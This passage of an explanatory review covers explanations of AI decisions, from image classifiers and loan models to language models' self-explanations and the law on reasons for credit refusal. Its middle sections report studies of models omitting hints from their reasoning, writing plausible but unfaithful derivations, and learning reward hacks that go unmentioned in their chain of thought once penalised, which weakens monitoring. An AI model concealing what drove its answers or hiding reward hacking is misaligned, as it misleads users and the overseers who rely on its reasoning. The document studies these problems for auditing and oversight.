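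This case was typical. Across three networks and three image collections, sufficient sets covered about 4% of the image on average, while sets that were complete and matched the original confidence covered about 53%. A highlighted patch may therefore account for the label but leave most of the confidence unexplained.

Finding exact sets is too slow in general, so the algorithm approximates them. It ranks pixels by their estimated causal influence, then copies them one by one into a blank image and deletes them from the original. It stops when the classifier gives the new image the label with enough confidence and no longer gives it to the original. On one common network, this took about six seconds per image.

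"Sufficient" is also weaker here than it sounds. Kelly and Chockler prove that their sufficient explanations are equivalent to abductive explanations if they hold for every possible input. If the algorithm has tested a set of pixels only against a blank background, the explanation may not hold for other inputs. In one case, adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the label from "ladybug" to "eft" (a young newt).

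The masking value is a baseline, and it raises the same question as the baselines in the loan model. It also affects what the confidence means. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which uses the same tool, accepts that nearly every masked image is unlike the images in the training data. The 4% and the 75.7% describe how the network responds to such images, not the chance that the photograph shows a washbasin.

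Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) turn these causes into counterfactuals in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*. Given a brain scan that a classifier labels tumour-free, their program finds the most similar scan labelled "tumour" and takes the pixel values from that scan's causal explanation. It then gradually shifts a small rectangle of the first scan towards those values, and tries a larger rectangle if the label does not change. On brain scans and skin photographs, the counterfactuals stayed closer to the originals than those from methods that use a second network to generate the new image.

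Avoiding a second network helps with auditing, since any oddity in the result must come from the classifier or the search. But a doctor should not take the altered patch for a picture of early disease, because the program keeps only a sorted list of pixel values and discards their arrangement. Kelly and colleagues say that an audit does not require clinical plausibility. If an alteration that looks nothing like a tumour produces the label "tumour", the audit has found a fault.

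### Doubt about the output and doubt about the explanation

*ConformaDecompose* (2026) separates work that uses uncertainty to explain a model from work that measures how uncertain the explanations are. An output and its explanation can differ greatly in how uncertain they are. In the loan model, the contributions of 2, 1 and 2 are exact for their baseline, even if one refusal in three is wrong. Conversely, an attribution method that relies on random sampling can rank the features differently on each run, even when the output is almost certainly right.

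Calibrated Explanations uses no random sampling, so it gave practically identical weights in 30 runs on the same model. But the weights varied when Löfström and colleagues drew new training and calibration data and retrained the model for each run. The weight of the most influential feature typically varied by 5 to 7 percentage points on a set of German credit records, and by 16 or 17 on a set of liver patients. The interval next to a weight does not cover this variation, because the interval is calculated from one trained model and one calibration set.

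Uncertainty about the output is at best a rough guide to the reliability of its explanation. Zhu and colleagues tested on ten data sets whether SHAP attributions differ more between nearly identical cases when aleatoric uncertainty is high. With one of their measures, the correlation was positive on seven data sets but ranged from −0.31 to 0.68. With the same measure, the nearest counterfactual was consistently closer for uncertain outputs, which is unsurprising because ambiguous cases are those with differently labelled cases nearby. Based on these results, they suggest showing counterfactuals for ambiguous cases and attributions for clear ones. This is a sensible way to keep explanations short, but a close counterfactual is not necessarily reliable.

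A score for an explanation needs to be checked separately against a record. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), users saw explanations from a model that answers questions about images, each with a score labelled "AI Confidence that the explanation is accurate". The calibration of these scores accounted for about 60% of the variation in how accurately users judged the answers, and a similar share of the variation in how often they relied on the model too much.

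### What a combined display has to state

A lender could put an attribution, a counterfactual and a confidence figure on one page for the refused applicant. The page would need at least four statements to be read correctly:

| Item | Statement on the page | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The contributions divide up the gap between the model's scores for "refuse" and "approve". | Taking them as causes of missed repayments |
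| Foil and baseline | The foil is "approve", and the comparison is with an applicant who earns $30,000, has no debt and has been in the job for three years. | Concluding from income's contribution of 0 that a higher income would not help |
| What is held fixed | An income just over $50,000 would lead to "approve" if the debt stayed at $20,000 and the time in the job at one year. | Changing jobs to earn more and being refused again |
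| Whose confidence | The model gives "refuse" a probability of 66.5%. | Reading 66.5% as the chance that the explanation is right |

The last statement has to name both the output and the measure, because "42% confident" in the loan model could mean either the margin by which "refuse" currently leads or the probability of "approve" at an income just over $50,000.

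## Explanations that language models write about their own answers

Suppose the lender puts the three formulas aside and asks a language model what a loan officer would do with the refused applicant. The model answers "refuse" and adds a justification:

> The debt of $20,000 is the main reason for my answer. I chose "refuse" over "refer" because the applicant has been in the job for only one year. With an income of $60,000, I would have answered "approve". I am 90% sure that an officer would refuse.

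These four sentences give all four kinds of explanation. Anyone who can run the model again can test each sentence separately, but nobody can check them against formulas, because the model's answer comes from billions of parameters.

| Claim | Kind | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The debt is the main reason | Causal | Change only the debt and see how much the answers change |
| "Refuse" over "refer" because of one year in the job | Contrastive | Lengthen the time in the job and see whether "refer" gains on "refuse" |
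| An income of $60,000 would have led to "approve" | Counterfactual | Enter that income in a new conversation and read the answer |
| 90% sure | Epistemic | Collect many answers given with 90% confidence and count how many were right |

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so the first two tests need many runs. Developers with access to a model's internal numbers can also check the second claim with contrastive attribution.

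Madsen, Chandar and Reddy used an early version of this approach in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024). They had no true explanation to compare with the model's, so they checked whether the model behaved as its explanation implied. The results depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation, which is a good reason to test the four sentences separately.

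### Testing the stated causes

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations often cited skills, personal traits and age, but never gender. The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. GPT-3.5 now chose the 54-year-old, described as a woman, 70% of the time, so gender had clearly affected its answers.

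To turn such comparisons into a score, Matton and colleagues calculate two numbers for each concept in a question:

- **Causal effect:** how far the distribution of answers moves when the concept changes. They measure this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 if nothing moves. For the gender swap it is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42.
- **Implied effect:** the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence. For gender it is 0.

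The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across concepts. It is high if the explanations mostly cite the concepts that matter most.

One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked which was "generally incompetent". The low-income man was asking for help with measurements, while the rich man was checking the oven. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this was undetermined.

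| Concept | Causal effect on GPT-4o | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| How wealthy they were | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The plain correlation for this question is −0.50. Matton and colleagues estimate −0.34, with a 90% interval from −0.92 to 0.28, because their statistical model also uses data from the other questions. GPT-4o's explanations cited the ambiguity of the two men's actions. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, GPT-4o frequently chose the man who was asking for help. Although "undetermined" was a sensible answer, the explanations left out a large part of what had produced it. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes GPT-4o decline to choose when a question mentions social groups.

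On 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. The intervals overlap widely, so the ranking is uncertain, and all three models are now old. The scores also don't show what the explanations omit, since GPT-3.5 scored highest on the bias questions even though its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's.

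In one medical case, a 19-year-old collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers (0.32), but the explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

Citing a factor that has little effect on the answer is weaker evidence against an explanation than omitting one that has a large effect, as in the nursing example. A model may have used a fact even if changing that fact alone makes no difference to the answer, as with the debt in the loan formulas. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated.

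### Planting a known cause

Researchers can also test causal claims by introducing a cause themselves, such as a hint in the question that a professor favours a certain answer. They look for cases where the model follows it, then check whether the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, mentions the hint.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026) reports acknowledgement rates as low as 25% for some kinds of hint in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*.

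Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. He compared their written reasoning with the final answers that users see, in 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested:

| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Reasoning does not** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

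In 67% of cases, the models did not mention the hint in their final answers. The share of cases in which they mentioned it only in their reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. When the hint was a professor's opinion, models mentioned it in both the reasoning and the final answer 58.8% of the time. When it was improperly obtained information, such as a leaked answer key, they most often mentioned it only in the reasoning (62.7%).

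Young obtained these figures by searching for keywords such as "professor", "leaked" and "pattern", so they don't measure how often a model admitted to using a hint. Reasoning that mentioned the professor only to dismiss the opinion would count as a mention, but a paraphrase such as "the person asking seems knowledgeable" would not. Young distinguishes mentioning a hint from faithfulness, and reports elsewhere that the choice of detection method can change measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

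Some of the 10,506 answers may also have been mistakes that the models would have made without any hint. *CRoS* (2026) describes a stricter test. It uses only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and every hint suggests a wrong answer. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to arrive at the hinted answer by guessing. The score is

(switches to the hinted answer whose reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

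Another language model judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the influence. This is better than a keyword search, although the judge can make mistakes too.

### Causes that nobody planted

Success with planted hints may not carry over to ordinary questions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on hint tests but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. They therefore built a program that looks for unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts and investigates its causes:

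1. Run a model on tens of thousands of prompts, 30 times each.
2. Have a second model read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an investigating model edit the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, and measure how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, a user wanted an explanation of an animation script. It contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the values 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. The model Gemma-3-27B wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the parameters were named "a" and "b" instead, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names led to the error, since "max" suggests an upper limit, which it isn't in this function.

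This is good evidence about one cause, but Karvonen and colleagues do not treat the resulting explanations as established truth. Many probably contain errors or leave out important causes. Their evaluations rely only on the measured effects of the edits.

They also tested whether tools that read a model's internal activations help identify causes. A second language model had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with any of three such tools than with only the conversation transcript. The tools' outputs often described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. For one tool, an explicit statement that one caused the other appeared for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. The comparison excluded activation patching and other interventions, because a tool that can intervene could simply run the experiment.

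### Feeding a model its own counterfactual

A language model's counterfactual claim is easier to check, because the input it describes can be tested on the model. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to predict whether a person's income exceeded $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each case had two to four features. The researchers collected each model's prediction for every possible combination of values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, so they knew exactly where its answers changed.

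They then asked the model to revise each case so that it would have given the other answer, and entered the revision in a new conversation. A counterfactual was valid if the answer changed. It was minimal if no smaller revision would have worked. The results for OpenAI's o3 show the trade-off:

| Result for o3 (income, houses, heart disease) | Asked for any counterfactual | Asked for the smallest |
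|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 100%, 100%, 100% | About 40% |
| Average overshoot when it changed, as a share of the full range | 16%, 42%, 50% | 2%, 1%, 2% |
| Exactly the smallest change | 4%, 0%, 0% | 26%, 24%, 18% |

When o3 wasn't asked to keep changes small, it often proposed extreme ones. To make a house cost more than $1.5 million, 46% of the time it proposed the largest house in the data, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. That would certainly change the answer, but it doesn't show which feature mattered or how much of it was enough. When asked for the smallest change, models usually changed too little. No model found the exact minimum in more than 32% of cases on any task.

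For the refused applicant, the first mistake would be like proposing an income of $200,000, no debt and ten years in the job. The second would be like promising approval at an income of $45,000 when the model still outputs "refuse". The second is worse because the applicant might act on it.

Mayne and colleagues investigated why the counterfactuals failed. The most likely explanation is that the models did not predict their own answers. In 30 samples, the reasoning of a version of DeepSeek-R1 described the decision boundary of some other model and never addressed whether DeepSeek-R1's own answer would change. Telling the model to predict its own answers step by step raised the share of valid counterfactuals only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Poor arithmetic does not explain the failures, since o3 picked the closest of four cases in all 1,000 trials of a separate test. Unstable answers do not explain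 them either. For Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the counterfactuals that had failed on the income task kept failing in all 50 rewordings of the question.

All seven models are much weaker than current ones. But the more capable ones among them did not do consistently better, so progress in general ability may not be enough. Mayne and colleagues point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would answer in a separate conversation.

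Karvonen and colleagues tried this kind of training in 2026. They showed models their own transcripts, asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour, and used measured outcomes as the correct answers. The trained models became substantially better at predicting the effects of edits, and the improvement carried over to behaviour that the training had not covered, to prompts from a different source, and to hint tests. Training models to write full explanations of their behaviour gave weaker and mixed results.

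A simpler remedy is for the lender to run the model on an income of $60,000, which takes seconds, and check the third sentence of the justification before the applicant reads it. Finding the smallest sufficient income takes more runs, but a search program can do that without relying on the model's explanation of its own answer.

### Confidence stated in words

A language model's statement "I am 90% sure" can be wrong in two ways. The model may have assigned its answer, such as "refuse", a lower probability when it chose it, such as 66.5%, and the probability itself may not match how often such answers are right. Only the second is a calibration failure in the usual sense. Readers may also attach different percentages to phrases such as "probably".

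*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, and calls the difference the calibration gap. In experiments with multiple-choice and short-answer questions, people who read the model's default explanations tended to overestimate how accurate its answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

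Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence narrowed both the calibration gap and the gap between how well people and models could tell right answers from wrong ones. This is encouraging because the answers do not have to change, but it helps only if the internal confidence is well calibrated.

The effect of length also matters when justifying the refusal. The lender can get a full page of explanation by asking for one, but the request gives no new information about what an officer would do. A manager might still take the page as better support for the answer than four sentences, and four sentences as better support than one.

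### Good arguments that are false accounts

A language model's explanation can be a good argument for its answer, with true premises that support the conclusion, and still be a false account of how the answer arose. The account is true only if the answer depended on the things it mentions. Suppose a model has memorised the answer to a mathematics problem and then writes a valid proof of it. The proof is an excellent reason to accept the answer, but a false account of how the model found it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that models' explanations of themselves can convince people without being faithful in this sense.

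*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes how to produce such texts on purpose. In one condition, the researchers gave a model the correct answer and asked for convincing step-by-step reasoning for it. In another, they added the remark "I think the answer is", followed by the correct answer and an expression of doubt. They kept only cases where the model was wrong without the remark, was right with it, and did not mention it in the reasoning, so a reader would see no sign that the remark had made the difference.

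Models also misdescribe how they reached an answer when they have not been told to hide anything. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) discusses a study in which Anthropic traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the model started from an answer it had been given and wrote a plausible derivation that did not match the computation. A reader could not have detected the mismatch from the text alone.

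*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested whether models can tell a bad step from a good one by showing them their own reasoning in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged an illogical step in all 13 responses where people had confirmed one, while Qwen 72B did so in only 3 of 10. The paper suggests that the strongest models are aware of their errors. But Claude also flagged 40 of the 56 other responses, so its perfect score may largely reflect a tendency to flag responses in general.

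Reading the reasoning more carefully will not settle whether the answer depended on it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) asks instead whether information passes from the prompt to the answer through the written reasoning, and sets three conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning determines the answer.
- **Completeness:** the reasoning contains everything in the prompt that is relevant to the answer.
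- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer.

A made-up derivation can satisfy the first condition and fail the third. Suppose the model writes that the applicant's debt is too high. A researcher replaces this with "the debt is low" and lets the model continue. If it still answers "refuse", it probably based the answer directly on the application rather than on the written reasoning.

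The right standard for an explanation depends on what the reader wants to know. A manager who only wants to know whether "refuse" is right can accept a sound argument from any source. Someone checking whether the model discriminates needs a true account of how it reached its answer, because a biased model can write good arguments about skills and experience.

### What happens when a penalty reaches the reasoning

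Training can accidentally widen the difference between a model's written reasoning and its behaviour. Developers often reward a model for completing tasks, and the model may learn reward hacking, which means scoring well through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. For example, it might write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Developers can reasonably penalise such shortcuts, but if they also penalise them in the written reasoning, the model can avoid part of the penalty by no longer mentioning them.

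Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which this happened. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

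Most hacks still appeared in the reasoning, but with fewer of the telltale words, so the fall of 61% does not mean that 61% of the openly discussed hacks disappeared or went unmentioned. If hacks increased by 26%, like the features associated with them, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. For someone monitoring the model, the fourfold rise in silent hacks is the more serious change, but a monitor that counted only words would have reported an improvement.

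Penalizing only the output may not prevent this. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports experiments with such a penalty in simplified environments. Models that lost reward for mentioning a form of cheating in their output also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning. Google's comparison run did not show this effect, so it probably depends on details of the training.

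### When the answer depends on the written steps

Defenders of written reasoning make the strong objection that most of these tests use answers a model could give without writing anything, such as one suggested by a professor's hint. But a language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each token. If a hard problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text is then part of the computation, and a false intermediate result would usually lead to a wrong answer.

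Two 2025 studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), one by Scott Emmons and colleagues and the other by Sydney Von Arx, found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. In an experiment described in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, answers depended more on the written reasoning when problems required more computation, and in models trained specifically to reason. Size alone did not have this effect, and larger models without such training tended to bypass their written reasoning.

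However, a model may need only part of the reasoning it writes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Young reports that Ye and colleagues found the text has less influence on the answer after about 70 to 85% of its length. Reasoning that a model needs for a calculation can also omit other influences on its answer. For example, a model might have to write out an applicant's monthly repayments to work out whether they are affordable, but the applicant's gender could still change its final judgement without being mentioned.

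Models also need written steps for fewer problems than before. *astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI's Astra model can do much more without a chain of thought than its predecessor, and has more control over what it writes when it uses one. The article quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that the ability to rely on monitoring the chain of thought is "progressively diminishing".

The reply therefore gives good grounds for reading the reasoning behind a long derivation, at least in models that still need to write it out. It gives little reason to trust the model's justification for refusing the loan, because the application contains only three numbers and the model could have answered "refuse" without writing out any reasoning. To find out whether the debt mattered, the lender has to change the debt figure and run the model again.

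## Reasons for refusal that the law requires

A lender can find out whether an applicant's debt mattered by changing the debt figure and running the model again, but it still has to decide what to tell the applicant. United States law requires the lender to give its main reasons for a refusal, and European Union (EU) law gives people a right to learn how an automated system used their data. These laws do not use words such as "causal" or "contrastive", so we have to infer from their wording which kinds of explanation they require.

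### Principal reasons in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles refused applicants to a statement of the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. Under the wording quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action*, a lender may not simply cite its internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score. "The refuse score was the highest" would be a true causal explanation of the applicant's refusal but would not meet this requirement.

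Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on these rules, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. A lender must disclose a principal reason even if its connection with credit is unclear to the applicant, as with "age of automobile". If an application passes the scoring system but an officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from the officer's review. Regulation B therefore requires a faithful causal explanation.

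However, the explanation can be brief. The lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary sets no number of reasons, but states that more than four are unlikely to help.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose a credit score they used and the key factors that lowered it. Under the commentary, those factors do not count as the reasons for refusal. They explain the score, whereas the reasons for refusal explain the lender's decision.

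### A comparison that the applicant does not see

When a model uses hundreds of features, the lender needs a way to pick out the principal reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable methods and allows any other that gives substantially similar results. Both methods select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of applicants who only just passed or of all applicants.

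Suppose that the lender drops "refer" and approves anyone whose approve score is higher than their refuse score. That happens when I + T − D is above 4, so income and time in the job add points and debt subtracts them. With invented averages for a lender whose applicants mostly pass easily, the comparison looks like this:

| | Income (I) | Debt (D) | Years in the job (T) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
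| Refused applicant | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Average of those who just passed | 5.1 | 2 | 1 | 4.1 |
| Average of all applicants | 4 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

The applicant falls short only on income when compared with those who just passed. Against all applicants, the largest shortfall is 3 points for time in the job, while income and debt are each 1 point short. The lender could therefore give either "income" or "length of employment" as the main reason, without having to state which comparison it used. The notice is a contrastive explanation, but it does not show the applicant the foil or the baseline.

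Barocas and colleagues point out that neither method measures the distance to the decision boundary, where the output changes. The first method comes fairly close, because its comparison group lies just beyond the boundary, but the average member of that group may differ from the applicant in ways that approval does not require. They also note that it is unclear whether lenders use either method.

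A reason chosen this way may not be useful advice. If the lender brings back "refer", an applicant who is given "length of employment" as the reason and waits will eventually get "refer", but never "approve". Barocas and colleagues nevertheless see a case for principal reasons, because an applicant who learns only about the easiest change may never find out which features counted most against them, and may reasonably feel entitled to know.

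### The withdrawn guidance on algorithms

The CFPB had also issued guidance on machine learning. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered lenders' duty to give reasons when they use complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) covered whether lenders using artificial intelligence may rely on the reasons listed in the bureau's sample forms. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*.

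The withdrawal did not remove the duty to give reasons, which comes from Regulation B. The commentary still requires accurate reasons and makes no exception for models that are hard to explain. A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 changed other parts of the regulation. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists changes to the provisions on discriminatory-effects claims, discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose credit programs, but none to the notice of reasons.

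### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. These are mainly decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company that only supplies a score may also have to comply. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes the *SCHUFA* ruling, under which the score counts as the decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

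In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision-making mechanism worked and of its result. Wachter and colleagues had written in 2017 that the regulation contained no legally binding right to an explanation.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled that this explanation was not enough, but the authority in charge of enforcing the ruling decided that it was. When she challenged that decision, a second court appointed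 an expert, who proposed disclosing her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could verify this information.

The CJEU held that the agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her personal data the agency used and how. A complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because a person could not readily understand it. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex. The court tied these requirements to the right to contest an automated decision, which people cannot exercise effectively without understanding the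 reasons for the decision.

The judgment also suggests a counterfactual form of explanation. The Austrian court "could" find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data "would have led to a different result". The judgment leaves that decision to the national court and does not establish that one counterfactual is always enough. The refused applicant would not learn from "an income above $50,000 would have led to approval" that the model also used debt and time in the job. A lender would be safer also naming those features and stating how changes to them would have affected the result.

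Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secret protection allowed it to withhold further details. Under the ruling, a company that makes this argument must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a general rule that put trade secrets first. The EU may still change the GDPR. A proposal to amend it was before the European Parliament in August 2026, according to *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026).

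### When a person decides with a model's help

If an officer makes the final decision and does not rely heavily on the model, the GDPR right may not apply. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more of these cases because it applies to decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Affected people can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision" (European Commission, *Article 86*). This wording calls for a causal explanation of the whole decision, including what the officer did with the output, but does not specify a foil or require a counterfactual. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

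The start date of Article 86 is harder to establish, but under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the general date of 2 August 2026 applies. In 2026, the EU postponed the main obligations for systems of this kind from that date to 2 December 2027, but the delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) describes the delay as covering the obligations of both providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system), which could be read as including Article 86.

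A lender could reply that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, and that if those rules don't apply yet, there may be no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover. But the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation, attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that were not yet in place, and a lender can tell an applicant why it refused a loan without either. The earlier date therefore seems the better reading, though an applicant cannot safely rely on it until a court or regulator confirms it.

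None of these American or European provisions expressly requires a lender to state how confident the model was or how often it is right, so an applicant can receive every disclosure the law requires without getting an epistemic explanation of the output.

### The case for counterfactuals and the objections

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals partly because they thought the GDPR offered people so little. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better result. They thought none of this required revealing a model's inner workings. For example, "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan" describes how the decision depended on facts about the applicant, and discloses few of the lender's secrets. They recommended giving counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable automated decisions,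 even when a person was also involved or the effects were minor.

After *Dun & Bradstreet*, the claim that there is no right to an explanation no longer holds. But the judgment strengthens the proposal to use counterfactual explanations, because the court suggested telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result, which closely resembles a counterfactual.

Barocas and colleagues argue that counterfactuals and principal reasons look more objective than they are. Both single out a few features, and both depend on assumptions that people easily overlook. Some of these assumptions affect recourse, such as that a person can change one feature without changing others, that the model will stay the same, and that the change won't affect the rest of the applicant's life. For instance, paying off a debt might bring approval but leave the applicant without the savings to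 pay rent.

Such explanations also assume that a model has only two outputs and that moving a feature in the recommended direction never makes the outcome worse. The first assumption is false for the loan model, because an applicant who avoids "refuse" may only get "refer".

Barocas and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection, about power. People value these explanations because they help applicants make their own choices, yet the lender decides which features an applicant hears about. A well-meaning lender has to guess what is best for the applicant, or collect more private information to find out. A less scrupulous lender can name the features that serve its own interests. For example, a lender that also sells debt-consolidation loans would benefit from naming debt.

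Giving applicants more counterfactuals reduces this power but reveals more of the model. In the loan model, three counterfactuals can reveal the whole boundary between "refuse" and "approve", because the boundary is a flat plane and three points that are not in a line determine a plane. Three counterfactuals would reveal less of a large neural network, but an online tool that answered unlimited questions would pose a similar risk to the lender.

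These objections count most against using counterfactuals as advice, and less against using them to contest a decision. The objection about power applies at least as strongly to Regulation B, which lets the lender choose a comparison group without disclosing it.

### Three readings of "your debt is too high"

A lender that compares the refused applicant with all applicants could list debt among its reasons and write "your debt is too high". The applicant could take this sentence in three ways:

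| Reading | What the sentence claims | For this applicant | When it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The debt helped to produce the refusal. | True, because it raised the refuse score to 3 | The lender refused under a rule that did not consider debt. |
| Comparison | The debt is higher than that of the comparison group. | True of all applicants, who owe $10,000 on average, but false of those who just passed, who owe $20,000 | The comparison group owes as much or more. |
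| Advice | A lower debt would lead to approval. | False, because even with no debt the applicant would not get "approve" | No reduction in debt is enough by itself. |

The advice would be correct for someone with the same debt and time in the job who earned $40,000, because reducing the debt below $10,000 would lead to approval. The lender could send both people the same sentence, and it would accurately state a cause of both refusals, but only the person earning $40,000 would benefit from acting on it.

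Regulation B does not require the lender to prevent this misunderstanding. An explanation in the form the CJEU suggested would make it less likely, because the lender would have to say that no change in debt alone would have altered the result. The lender could write: "Your debt of $20,000 counted against you, but paying it off would not by itself have led to approval. We would have approved your application if your income had been above $50,000, with the same debt and time in your job."

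## Experiments on how people understand each kind

A lender's letter can present an applicant's debt as a cause, a comparison or a piece of advice, but the choice matters only if people understand these wordings differently. Few researchers have tested whether they do. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations. Only 21% of the papers included any test with users, and about 7% tested a specific property of the method they proposed.

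Many of the existing tests follow a similar plan. Participants see a system's outputs with explanations, then predict its outputs for new cases without explanations. If they learned something about the system from the explanations, they should predict its outputs better than people who did not read them.

### "Because" and "if"

Warren and colleagues tested people's understanding of SafeLimit, an invented phone app that tells people whether they are over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It applies a standard formula to five features: units of alcohol, body weight, time spent drinking, gender, and whether the person's stomach is full or empty. The 127 participants first guessed the app's answer in 40 cases, seeing the answer after each guess. The causal group also read sentences such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". The counterfactual group read that John would have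 been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4, and the control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then predicted the app's answers for 40 new cases, without feedback or explanations.

| | Counterfactual (41 people) | Causal (43 people) | No explanation (43 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, both halves | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanations | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
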